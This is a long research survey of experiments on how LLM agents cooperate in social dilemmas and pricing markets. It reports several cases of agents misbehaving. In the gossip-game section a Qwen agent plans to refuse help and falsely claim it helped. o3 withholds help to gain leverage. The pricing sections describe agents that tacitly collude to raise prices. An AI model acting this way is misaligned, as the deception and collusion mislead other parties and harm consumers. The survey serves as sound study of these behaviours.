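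Higher contributions did not make the o3-mini agents richer. Without punishment, a mean contribution of 12.6 tokens would have given each agent about 47.5 tokens a round. At high effort they earned 37.0, less than if they had all contributed nothing. Each punishment destroys four tokens, so the gap equals two to three punishments per agent per round.

Sanctions also make it harder to tell generosity from self-interest. If all seven agents share a pool, an agent that contributes everything loses about 15 tokens after receiving its share of the return. If it expects each of the other six to spend one token punishing it for giving nothing, it would expect to lose 18 tokens by not contributing, so even a purely selfish agent would contribute.

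Every model in this experiment, including the ordinary ones, had to write its reasoning alongside its decision, and the prompt for choosing a group told it to "reason deeply". Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens under these instructions. The experiment therefore compares models with different training and can't show what happens when a model stops reasoning.

Llama's reasoning was not especially good. In one example, it justified contributing all 20 tokens as a way to maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong in the contribution stage, where a contributor gets back much less than it puts in. Some of the cooperation that made the older models look prosocial may have come from misunderstanding the payoffs.

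The researchers also tested Llama and o1-mini under several other payoff settings, with one run per model in each. When the multiplier changed, Llama still contributed nearly everything and o1-mini still contributed little. At a multiplier of 2.5, o1-mini contributed only 1.4 tokens, even though an agent loses less by contributing when the multiplier is higher. With only one run, we can't tell whether o1-mini was responding to the multiplier or the result was chance.

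### Changing the amount of thinking in one model

Extended thinking had little effect on cooperation in other experiments with fixed models. Affonso tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking across ten cooperation games, most of them lasting ten rounds. The two versions cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. By comparison, cooperation fell 63 percentage points when Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps.

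The differences may be small partly because the standard versions also wrote some text before choosing. Even with thinking off, they may have reasoned about the game in their visible replies, so the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested Gemini 3 Flash at four reasoning settings and dealt with this problem by telling it to give only a decision at the lowest one. The model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and was given a score for how similar its decision-making was to the other player's. At every setting, it defected when the score was low and cooperated when it was high. More reasoning mainly made the switch from defection to cooperation sharper. Each condition had only ten answers, but an effect as large as GPT-4o's would have been visible.

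The results from fixed models don't agree. Prompting GPT-4o to reason in steps greatly reduced its cooperation, extended thinking barely changed how much three later models cooperated, and higher reasoning effort may have increased o3-mini's contributions.

### Newer models in a repeated game

The models in the 2025 papers were outdated by October 2026. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares two later generations. The first study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The second used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, with thinking set to high or above.

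Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, presented as a choice between two investment projects. If both players cooperated, each earned 5 points, and if both defected, each earned 3. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2. The models were told they were playing someone from an online pool, but the partner was a script. A "generous" script always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An "extortionist" script cooperated just enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating, while ensuring that the model never outscored it. The experimenters also varied the partner's reputation and the facial expression it showed after each round.

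The newer models did not cooperate less. Claude's cooperation rate was 56.8% for the older version and 56.7% for the newer one, while OpenAI's rose from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 cooperated 52.3% of the time.

These averages don't show how much cooperation depended on the partner. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous scripts and 18% with extortionists. The older models cooperated 74% of the time with generous scripts. The paper gives 33% for extortionists, but that is also its figure for partners with a bad reputation, and its other averages imply a rate between 20 and 28%. Either way, the newer models distinguished more sharply between partners who returned cooperation and partners who exploited it, which an agent's owner would usually want.

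### The harmony game

To test whether the models understood the payoffs, de Melo and colleagues also had them play a harmony game, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma but has no conflict between individual and group interests. A player who cooperates gets 8 points if the partner cooperates and 7 if the partner defects. A player who defects gets 7 points if the partner cooperates and 3 if the partner defects. Cooperating therefore earns a player more points whatever the partner does.

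The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. Their explanations often mentioned matching the partner's behaviour, and they kept responding to reputation and facial expressions, which should not matter in this game. The newer models cooperated in every round. If a model defects when cooperation is plainly better for it, its choices in a prisoner's dilemma are poor evidence of generosity or selfishness.

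Even when the experimenters set thinking to its minimum, the newer models defected in only one of 54 harmony games. The ability to read the payoffs therefore seems to come largely from training, and much less from the amount of reasoning before each move. A thinking mode doesn't guarantee that ability either. The team also tested six models with downloadable weights, two of them "thinking" versions, and none cooperated fully in the harmony game.

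de Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their two generations differ in training data, size and safety tuning as well as in reasoning. The procedure differed too. In the second study, the models had to explain every decision, while the main runs of the first study left explanations out because asking for them can change behaviour. The comparison is good evidence that a newer generation of reasoning models can cooperate well in this setting, but it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

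### The last round

Because the generous script always rewards cooperation, a player who only wants points should cooperate with it for 19 rounds and then defect.

Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of all 90 games, whereas GPT-4o had cooperated in 72% of its last rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of all 90 games, as Claude 3.5 had in all of its games. Gemini 3 cooperated in 26 of 30 games when the partner's reputation was good, 20 of 30 when it was unknown and 9 of 30 when it was bad.

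All three newer models reason at length, so their reasoning alone can't explain why one always defects at the end and another never does. Someone who knows that an agent runs on GPT-5.2 might therefore defect a round before it does, while someone facing Claude could defect in the final round without losing its cooperation beforehand.

### Three explanations

Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning confines models to individual rationality. In their public goods game, keeping the points is the dominant action, meaning it earns more whatever the others do. A model that works through the payoffs should reach this conclusion, while one that answers directly may default to the cooperative behaviour its training encouraged. GPT-4o's five-step answer and GPT-5.2's defection in the last round both fit this account.

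But some models defect without reasoning first, as DeepSeek-V3 did in the prisoner's dilemma and Gemini 3 Flash did when its similarity score was low. Claude 3.7 reasoned and still cooperated. Even o1 did not simply look for the dominant action. It cooperated more when Li and Shirado gave it more points to start with, even though the extra points did not make contributing the higher-scoring choice.

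Agents can also be uncooperative when no dominant action explains it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help each other without losing anything themselves.

OpenAI's o3 still withheld help. The paper reports 373 uses of terms such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate" in o3's private reasoning across its runs, although the task involved no market and no money. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, hardly ever reasoned about withholding help but did badly because it made mistakes, so a poor group result isn't always a sign of selfishness.

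A second explanation is that the prompt leaves the goal open and reasoning changes which goal the model adopts. The dictator game requires no strategy, because giving nothing obviously leaves the giver with the most points. Yet all four reasoning versions gave less than their counterparts. Reasoning, or the training that came with it, must therefore have changed how much weight the models put on their own points. None became purely selfish, since even DeepSeek-R1 gave away more than a quarter.

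If the lack of a stated goal causes the gap between models that reason and models that don't, stating a goal should shrink it. The evidence partly supports this. Kundu and colleagues told nine models to maximise their own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Eight defected essentially every time, in line with CoopEval's results for models with and without reasoning. The ninth, GPT-4o, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. The agents in the two 2025 papers had no stated goal. This explanation also predicts that reasoning will raise cooperation when the stated goal is to maximise the group's total, but neither paper tested that.

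The remaining explanation is that reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in other parts of their training. This is the most plausible reason why the gaps between paired models are so much larger than the effect of switching on thinking. In Affonso's data, a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than whether it was a reasoning model. But training can't explain why GPT-4o cooperated less when prompted to reason in steps, because the model stayed the same. The dominant action and the open goal could each explain that result, and they may work together, because once GPT-4o treated its own payoff as the goal, comparing the payoffs would lead it to keep the points.

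### Is defecting in a one-shot game a mistake?

Li and Shirado treat the fall in cooperation as a failure of social intelligence. But under standard game theory, the correct choice in their one-shot game depends on the player's goal, which the prompt did not specify. Contributing is correct for a player that cares about the group's total. If the player cares only about its own points, it should keep them, since it will never meet the others again, and GPT-4o's 96% contribution rate is a mistake.

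Whether an agent in a deployed system should contribute depends on whom it works for. A company that runs all four agents would want them to contribute, because that doubles the group's points. Each of four rival companies would do better if its own agent held back.

The ten-round game gives more reason to call o1's behaviour a mistake. Its agents did not know at first that the game would repeat, but they could see that the rounds kept coming. If the others play the grim strategy, a contributor earns 200 points a round and a defector 250 once, then 100, so contributing is at least as good when the chance of another round is

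(250 − 200)/(250 − 100) = 1/3

or more. The o1 groups stayed near 20% cooperation, which left each member with about 1,185 points instead of a possible 2,000. No agent could have fixed this alone, since a lone contributor gets only 50 points in a round. The agents failed to coordinate on an outcome that every one of them would have preferred.

There is also an argument for cooperating in a single round. Two copies of one model will often choose alike, whereas the case for defection assumes that the other player's choice is fixed. Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality is that players who know they reason alike should compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. This comparison is valid under evidential decision theory, where a player's own choice is evidence about the other's, but not under causal decision theory, because one player's choice does not affect the other's.

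Kundu and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation that many of their models used. In their game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.5. The same approach can be applied to Li and Shirado's public goods game. A player who contributes, and whose three partners each contribute with probability s, expects 50 × (1 + 3s) points. If everyone keeps their points, each player has 100, so contributing is better when s is above one third.

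Six of the nine models behaved roughly in line with this calculation. They always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, reasoning that an identical player would also see that defection is dominant. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and went back to defecting above that.

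The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the group's total. Reasoning from self-interest can therefore lead to either cooperation or defection, depending on what an agent believes about its partner. That belief is easy to manipulate, since Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A partner that supplied a false score could get such an agent to cooperate and then defect against it.

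## Does asking agents to reflect raise cooperation?

One way to make an agent reflect before it acts is to ask in its prompt what would happen if everyone made the same choice. A player that expects its copies to choose as it does has reason to consider this question. Researchers also use "reflection" to mean reviewing past rounds or criticizing a move the agent is about to make. Each kind of reflection is added at a different point in the agent's decision loop.

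| Addition | When it happens | What the model reads | First decision it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on past rounds | After a round | Its stored moves, payoffs and messages | The next one |
| Criticism of a proposed move | Between proposal and action | The proposal, sometimes with reasons | The current one |
| Universalization prompt | Before the decision | A statement of what happens if everyone acts the same way | The current one |

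Li and Shirado had GPT-4o criticize and reconsider its proposed move, and cooperation fell by 57.7%. Their game had no earlier rounds, so the result is weak evidence about agents that review what others have done.

### Removing reflection from a gossip game

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing agents' reflection on past rounds. Their framework, ALIGN, lets agents gossip publicly about each other. Nine copies of one model play a donation game in which a donor can give up 1 point so that a recipient gains 5. No pair meets twice, so a recipient never gets the chance to help the donor in return. The recipient does post a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism, and every later donor can read it. This lets agents help those who have helped others, which is known as indirect reciprocity.

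Suppose all agents help only recipients with a clean record, and a point earned one round later is worth γ points now. An agent alternates between giving and receiving, so with cost c and benefit b, continued helping is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

A donor who refuses gets nothing from then on, so helping is at least as good as refusing when γ ≥ c/b, which is 0.2 here. In the prompt, γ was 0.99 and the game continued indefinitely, which makes helping worth about 198 points. But if nobody else helps, a donor who helps only loses points, so everyone refusing is also stable.

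After each interaction, both agents review their records and the public messages, then write down how best to pursue their goal, which the prompt defines as their own long-run payoff. The code stores these reflections for later rounds. The table shows cooperation rates (in per cent) with and without the reflection module, and standard errors over five runs.

| Model | With reflection | Without reflection | Scaffold effect (points) |
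|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 98 ± 2 | 97 ± 2 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 94 ± 2 | 99 ± 1 | −5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 ± 1 | 98 ± 2 | +1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 ± 3 | 100 ± 0 | −6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 ± 22 | 98 ± 2 | −38 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 ± 16 | 0 ± 0 | +73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 ± 24 | 0 ± 0 | +69 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reflection isn't the main cause of cooperation, but that it keeps weaker models from defecting permanently. They note that Gemini cooperated more than 90% of the time without reflection, but don't mention that it cooperated 60% of the time with reflection. Reflection made a large difference to three of the eight models, and it reduced cooperation in one of those three.

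Even the large effects rest on few independent observations. Each agent is a donor only four times, so a run has 36 decisions, and early refusals can lead to more refusals. Qwen's standard error of 24 points is about the maximum possible for five results between 0 and 100%, so nearly all of its runs must have ended close to full cooperation or close to none. Qwen's effect is therefore roughly three or four cooperative runs out of five, compared with none. The experimenters also set the models' sampling randomness to zero, so a model that opens with a refusal in one run will probably do so in the others, and five identical failures are less informative than five independent ones would be.

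The ablation may have removed the agents' private record of past rounds as well as reflection. According to the paper, agents without the module acted only on their current observations and the message history. However, they still did some reasoning if the ablation kept the standard donor prompt's request for a short justification before the action.

Qwen's recovery depended on the version of the game. When donors could post their own account of what they had done alongside the recipient's, Qwen's cooperation fell to 0%, even though its agents still wrote reflections. In one reflection, an agent reasoned that nobody had a record yet, so it could refuse to help, claim to have helped and leave later donors unsure whom to believe.

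### A planner and an evaluator

Some agents combine reflection on past rounds with criticism of their plans. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) prompted the model for a long-term strategy every five rounds. They then prompted the same model to criticise the strategy and suggest improvements, and gave the revised plan to the agent choosing the moves.

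Six agents, in two teams of three, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompts used "action_a" and "action_b" for the moves so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the choice. Agents could leave a match early. In one tournament, everyone played everyone for personal points. In another, agents played only against the opposing team and tried to maximise their own team's score. In the last, agents played both teammates and opponents and were told to pursue both personal and team scores. The table gives average cooperation rates in per cent.

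| Model | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 | 23 | 32 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21 | 13 | 43 |
| Cogito 14B | 50 | 59 | 55 |

Tonini and Galke tested whether repeated play and team rivalry together produce more cooperation than either does alone, as a theory about human evolution predicts. Two of the three models fit the prediction. But all three tournaments used the planner and evaluator, so the results can't show whether they raised cooperation. Testing that would require running the same tournaments without them. Even then, the comparison would need care, because the planner and evaluator saw all of an agent's past matches while the agent choosing moves saw only the latest one, so removing them would also remove most of the agent's memory.

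The instructions may be a simpler explanation for the rise in the combined tournament. A team gets 6 points if two teammates both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so an agent that cares about the team's score should cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does. Qwen3 and Phi-4 did cooperate more with teammates than with agents from other teams. They also cooperated more in the first round of a match, before they knew who the opponent was, though an agent in that tournament could reasonably guess that it might be facing a teammate.

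### A critic inside coded rules

*Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, by de Curtò and de Zarzà, describes a more elaborate system that critiques each move before the agent makes it. A "solver" call to Llama-3.3-70B recommends cooperation or defection and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. A "critic" call then agrees or disagrees and gives its own confidence. An "aggregator", written in ordinary code, combines the two outputs. If they agree, it weights the solver's confidence at 0.7 and the critic's at 0.3. If they disagree, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and in some cases of strong disagreement the code reverses the recommendation.

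This recommendation only nudges the agent. Each agent has a propensity to cooperate, σ, which begins at about 0.55 on average, and a level of trust in the advice, which averages 0.35. If the advice is to cooperate and the confidence is 0.7, an average agent's chance of cooperating rises from 55% to 66%. After the round, a formula updates the propensity:

new σ = (1 − λ)σ + λ(0.40S + 0.35R + 0.25L)

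Here λ is the agent's learning rate. S moves the agent towards its neighbours' propensities, especially when they earn more than it does. R depends on the agent's own payoff, and L depends on the language model's advice.

In the main experiment, 40 agents played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network for 50 steps. At step 30, the experimenters set six agents' propensities to zero. They also ran the system without the coded social and payoff rules, so that only the model's advice changed an agent's propensity, and without the critic.

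| Version | Peak cooperation | Average over the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80% | 59.5% |
| Without the coded rules | 55% | 52.5% |
| Without the critic | 82.5% | 56.8% |

Reflection can't explain the gap between 80% and 55%, because both versions included the solver and critic. Removing the critic slightly raised the peak and slightly lowered the final rate, but each version was run only once, so either change could be due to chance. The critic's clearest effect was to lower average confidence in the last ten steps from 0.78 to 0.70.

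The advantage of the coded rules also shrank when the experiment used ten random starting points. Final cooperation averaged 61% with the rules and 60% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Peak cooperation was 82% with the rules and 70% without them, but a peak is the highest of 50 values, so a system that fluctuates more tends to have a higher one. Agents that chose at random peaked at 62.5% but ended at only 49%. De Curtò and de Zarzà accept that the two versions reach similar final levels, but argue that the rules keep the population adapting.

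One of the rules also favours cooperation by design. If p is an agent's payoff per neighbour, then

R = 1/(1 + exp(−0.8(p − 2)))

A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 5 points from each neighbour, the most anyone can earn, and the formula then sets a target of 92% cooperation. Under this rule, any high payoff is a reason to cooperate, even if it came from defecting, whereas a self-interested learner would conclude that defection is profitable.

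Raising the agents' average trust in the model's advice from 0.10 to 0.65 increased final cooperation from 49% to 83%. But final cooperation also depended on the adviser: it was 60% with Llama and only 34% with DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B, which were just as confident. A critic built on the same model as the solver offers little protection if both misjudge the situation in the same way.

### What if everyone did the same?

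The universalization prompt comes from GovSim's fishery, where the group can take half the stock each month without shrinking it. Each agent's sustainable catch therefore falls from 10 tons when the lake is full to 6 tons when the stock is down to 60 tons.

Piatti and colleagues suspected that agents overfished because they did not work out what would happen to the lake if others fished the same way. Moral philosophers have long proposed asking "What if everybody does that?" to test whether an action is permissible, and psychologists have found that people use this question to judge behaviour in social dilemmas. The experimenters therefore told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a given amount, which the code calculated from the current stock.

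Among models that did not last the full 12 months without it, the prompt increased average survival by 4 months and each agent's total catch by 29 tons, out of a possible 120. Both increases were statistically significant.

Timing helps to explain why the universalization prompt worked when ordinary reflection did not. Agents received the prompt before their first catch. GovSim's standard agents already review their memories and talk after fishing, but most of the weaker models emptied the lake in the first month, before they had done either.

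The added sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so they didn't have to calculate it. When Piatti and colleagues tested each model without a group to talk to, none chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time. The models' scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long their groups survived. The improvement may therefore come from the number and not from thinking about everyone else. The experiment compared the full sentence with no sentence, so it can't separate the two explanations. A further experiment could do so by stating the limit alone, or by asking the question without giving the limit.

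In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery test with eight of the original models and added four others. The table shows average survival in months.

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (new) | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 |
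| Qwen2.5-7B (new) | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o mini (new) | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (new) | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The main result held up, although the reproduction used only three runs for each of the original models. The nine models that failed without the prompt survived about six months longer with it. According to the paper's text, the smaller Qwen model lasted half the game and the larger one got worse, but the paper's tables show the results above. The Llama-2 models gained nothing from the prompt, even though it stated the limit.

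GPT-4o's results suggest that much of the prompt's effect comes from stating the exact limit. GPT-4o never overfished in either case, but its average catch rose from 71 to 116 tons per agent with the prompt. An appeal to restraint should not make a cautious agent fish more, whereas an exact limit would let it catch more without overfishing. GPT-4o mini's agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake without the prompt, but with it they averaged 10 tons a month, exactly the sustainable share.

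Agents can also learn about sustainable limits from other agents. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o mini agent in a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others argued for a sustainable limit, and every group lasted 12 months. With two GPT-4o mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, the lake lasted 3, 4 and 12 months in the three runs. With three GPT-4o mini agents, the lake collapsed after one month because the advice came too late. In the original study, preventing agents from talking increased overuse by 22%.

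### A substitute for reasoning or a change of focus?

If reflection substitutes for reasoning that a model lacks, it should help weak reasoners and do little for strong ones. The fishery results fit this well, since the prompt helped several weaker models survive and the strongest three already survived without it. In the gossip game, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini did equally well without reflection, while Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B needed it. Zhu and colleagues list the latter two as reasoning models, but the "Instruct" in their full names usually indicates a version that answers without extended thinking.

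But other models without extended thinking did not need reflection either. Some may help whether or not it benefits them. GPT-4o mini, for example, still helped 96% of the time when the game had a known last round, where a selfish agent should never help. DeepSeek-V3.1 in non-thinking mode is harder to explain that way, because it never helped when there was a known last round or no gossip. Yet in the open-ended game with gossip, it helped 99% of the time without the reflection module.

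Reflection can also change which facts a model considers, and this explains Gemini's result better. In one written reflection, a Gemini agent overlooked the public messages and decided not to help because it saw no way for others to reward or punish it later. A DeepSeek agent in thinking mode weighed the 1 point it would save against the 5 points it would lose each time a later donor refused to help it. Both agents were trying to maximise their own payoff. Removing the prompt's separate explanation of how to look for an equilibrium also raised Gemini's cooperation, from 60% to 91%. More deliberation apparently led this model to focus on the immediate loss from helping, although with only five runs its low starting rate may have been partly due to chance.

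Reflection can raise cooperation when helping already serves the agent's goal and the agent would otherwise miss that fact. Neither explanation implies that reflection makes agents more generous. When Zhu and colleagues removed gossip but kept the rest of the decision process, six of the eight models never helped. When they kept gossip but announced the last round, six helped 2% of the time or less. Refusing maximised an agent's own payoff in both games, so reflecting on how to maximise that payoff gave these models no reason to help.

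## What do written plans change?

In each round, an agent with plan notes reads the intentions and lessons it wrote in the previous round, so its reasoning can shape its choices in later rounds. A conclusion from round 3 can still guide the agent in round 150, long after the events behind it have dropped out of the visible history.

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments in which agents set prices as competing sellers. They cooperate by keeping prices high, so their customers pay more.

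### Two sellers in one market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents each set prices for a firm over 300 periods. Each prompt listed the unit cost, a price that no customer would pay more than, and the last 100 periods of prices, along with the agent's own sales and profits. It also included PLANS.txt and INSIGHTS.txt, two files the agent had written in the previous period. The agent then wrote down its thoughts, replaced the contents of both files and chose a price. Replacing the files erased any earlier notes that the agent did not copy into the new versions.

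The prompt set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents were not told the demand formula or that their competitor was a computer, and they could communicate only through their prices.

With the unit cost set to 1, a firm that charges p₁ against a rival's p₂ sells

100 × E₁ / (E₁ + E₂ + 1)

units, where E = exp((2 − p)/0.25) for each firm's price. The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives two benchmark prices from this formula. If s is each firm's share of all potential customers, the competitive price solves

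p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s)

which gives 1.47. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. A monopolist who owned both firms would also count the sales that each product takes from the other. That replaces 1 − s with 1 − 2s and gives 1.92.

| Prices | Profit per firm | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 each | 94 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 each | 73 |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 | 41.2 and 20.1 | 84 |

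The last row makes this a social dilemma for the sellers, because undercutting a rival who charges the monopoly price raises a firm's profit from 33.8 to 41.2. If the rival would respond by charging 1.47 forever, keeping the high price is at least as good when the chance of another period is

(41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39

or more. An agent that wants long-run profit can therefore have a sound reason to keep prices high. Customers then pay 31% more than at the competitive price and buy 23% less.

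### Two instruction texts

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the opening instructions. In both, they told the agent to seek long-run profit and explore many pricing strategies. In the "profitability text", they added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting text", they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

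Each text was used in 21 runs, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run. With the undercutting text, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With the profitability text, prices were substantially higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

The wording of the undercutting text seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on. It did not give them new information about demand, since fresh agents given either text said in 20 out of 20 trials that a price below a competitor's typically sells more.

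Garra reran the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the prompts and both note files. With the profitability text, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. With the undercutting text, only 29% did, and the average price was slightly below the competitive level. Plan notes therefore carry forward the agent's existing strategy, which can be a competitive one, and don't raise prices by themselves.

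In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the profitability text with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72, and average profit was 27.2. Between the two benchmarks, the average price was about 70% of the way to the monopoly level and the average profit 43%, although Fish and colleagues describe both as about halfway. GPT-5.2 therefore collected less of the monopoly profit than GPT-4 did, but its results show that high prices were not peculiar to a 2023 model. The rerun did not include the undercutting text or any change to the notes, so it is unknown whether either still affects GPT-5.2's prices.

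### The implantation test

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans for "price war" or "pricing war". They found 239 sentences, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from runs with the profitability text, where prices were higher.

That correlation is weak evidence that the notes affected prices. The instruction text could have caused both the worry and the high prices. The market could also have caused both, since an agent earning a high profit has more to lose from a price war.

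Another of their experiments changed the undercutting text to say that early profit is always preferable to later profit. The agents' plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, but the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before. The concern may have had no effect on prices, or the new preference for early profit may have offset its effect.

Fish and colleagues therefore changed the notes directly, a method they call implantation:

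1. They chose three sentences from the agents' own plans. One began "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war".
2. They took a finished run and restored it to the moment before one agent set its price, in one of periods 2 to 13. The instructions and the market history stayed as they had been.
3. They replaced that agent's plans with one of the three sentences and emptied its insights file.
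4. They had the model set a price and compared it with the price the agent had originally set in that period.

The 42 runs, each with two agents, 12 periods and three sentences, gave 3,024 comparisons. The implanted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average, about 4% of the monopoly markup. The increase was 0.058 in runs with the undercutting text and 0.020 in runs with the profitability text. Agents with the profitability text may already have been inclined to avoid price wars, which would explain the smaller increase.

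This is stronger evidence than the correlation because each comparison keeps the instructions, base model and market history the same, so none of them can explain the difference in price.

Step 3 also erases the agent's old notes, and that alone might have raised the price, but a second test makes this unlikely. Fish and colleagues implanted four sentences about undercutting in the same periods of the same runs, again emptying the insights file, and prices fell by 0.038. Because both tests erased the old notes, the gap of 0.077 between them must come from what the new sentences recommended. A single sentence produced this gap in a single period, and it is about 17% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices.

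The test measured only the next price, early in the game, so it can't show whether the effect grows or fades over the rest of the 300 periods. The implanted sentences also read like orders, so it is not surprising that the model followed them. The agents' own notes were longer and more mixed, and fewer than 0.3% of their sentences mentioned a price war. The experiment establishes that notes can change prices, but measuring how much of the original markup came from them would require running the two-seller market without notes.

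### Do the agents punish price cuts?

The agents expressed concern about price wars but responded only weakly to price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both firms' previous prices. With the profitability text, a rival's cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of about 0.01 in the agent's own price. With the undercutting text, the estimate was only 0.002. If the rival's cut were permanent, the first estimate implies that the agent would eventually lower its price by only 0.02.

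Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with rewards and punishments. Its direction fits that account, but its size is a problem, because a punishment of 0.02 would not deter a seller who can gain 7.4 points a period by undercutting. The estimate averages over price changes of every size, so it might not show a few sharp responses to large cuts. Alternatively, prices may have stayed high mainly because the agents rarely tested whether undercutting would be profitable.

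### Markets with different models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used the same kind of market with four sellers and models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. All were from their developers' cheapest tiers and ran with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and its own latest notes, which were a plan and an insight of at most 40 words each. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

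With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The collusion index in the table is 0 when average profit is at the competitive level and 1 when it is at the monopoly level. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of its last 50 periods.

| Market | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
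| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The index for GPT is below zero because prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left. Those customers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

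Prices tended to settle at a higher level in markets with Gemini agents. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods before they stopped changing in most markets without GPT. The index was 0.73 for two Gemini agents with two DeepSeek agents, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek alone.

Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In the market that mixed DeepSeek and Gemini agents, the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini agents 1.85. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. Lee reports the same order for the market with one agent from each model, but the figures for that market put Claude (0.16) slightly ahead of DeepSeek (0.12).

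The gap persists because the leader seldom responds to undercutting with a price cut of its own. After period 30, Gemini agents that had just been undercut lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired GPT-4 agents with different instructions. The agent given the text about profitability charged more and earned less than the agent given the text about undercutting.

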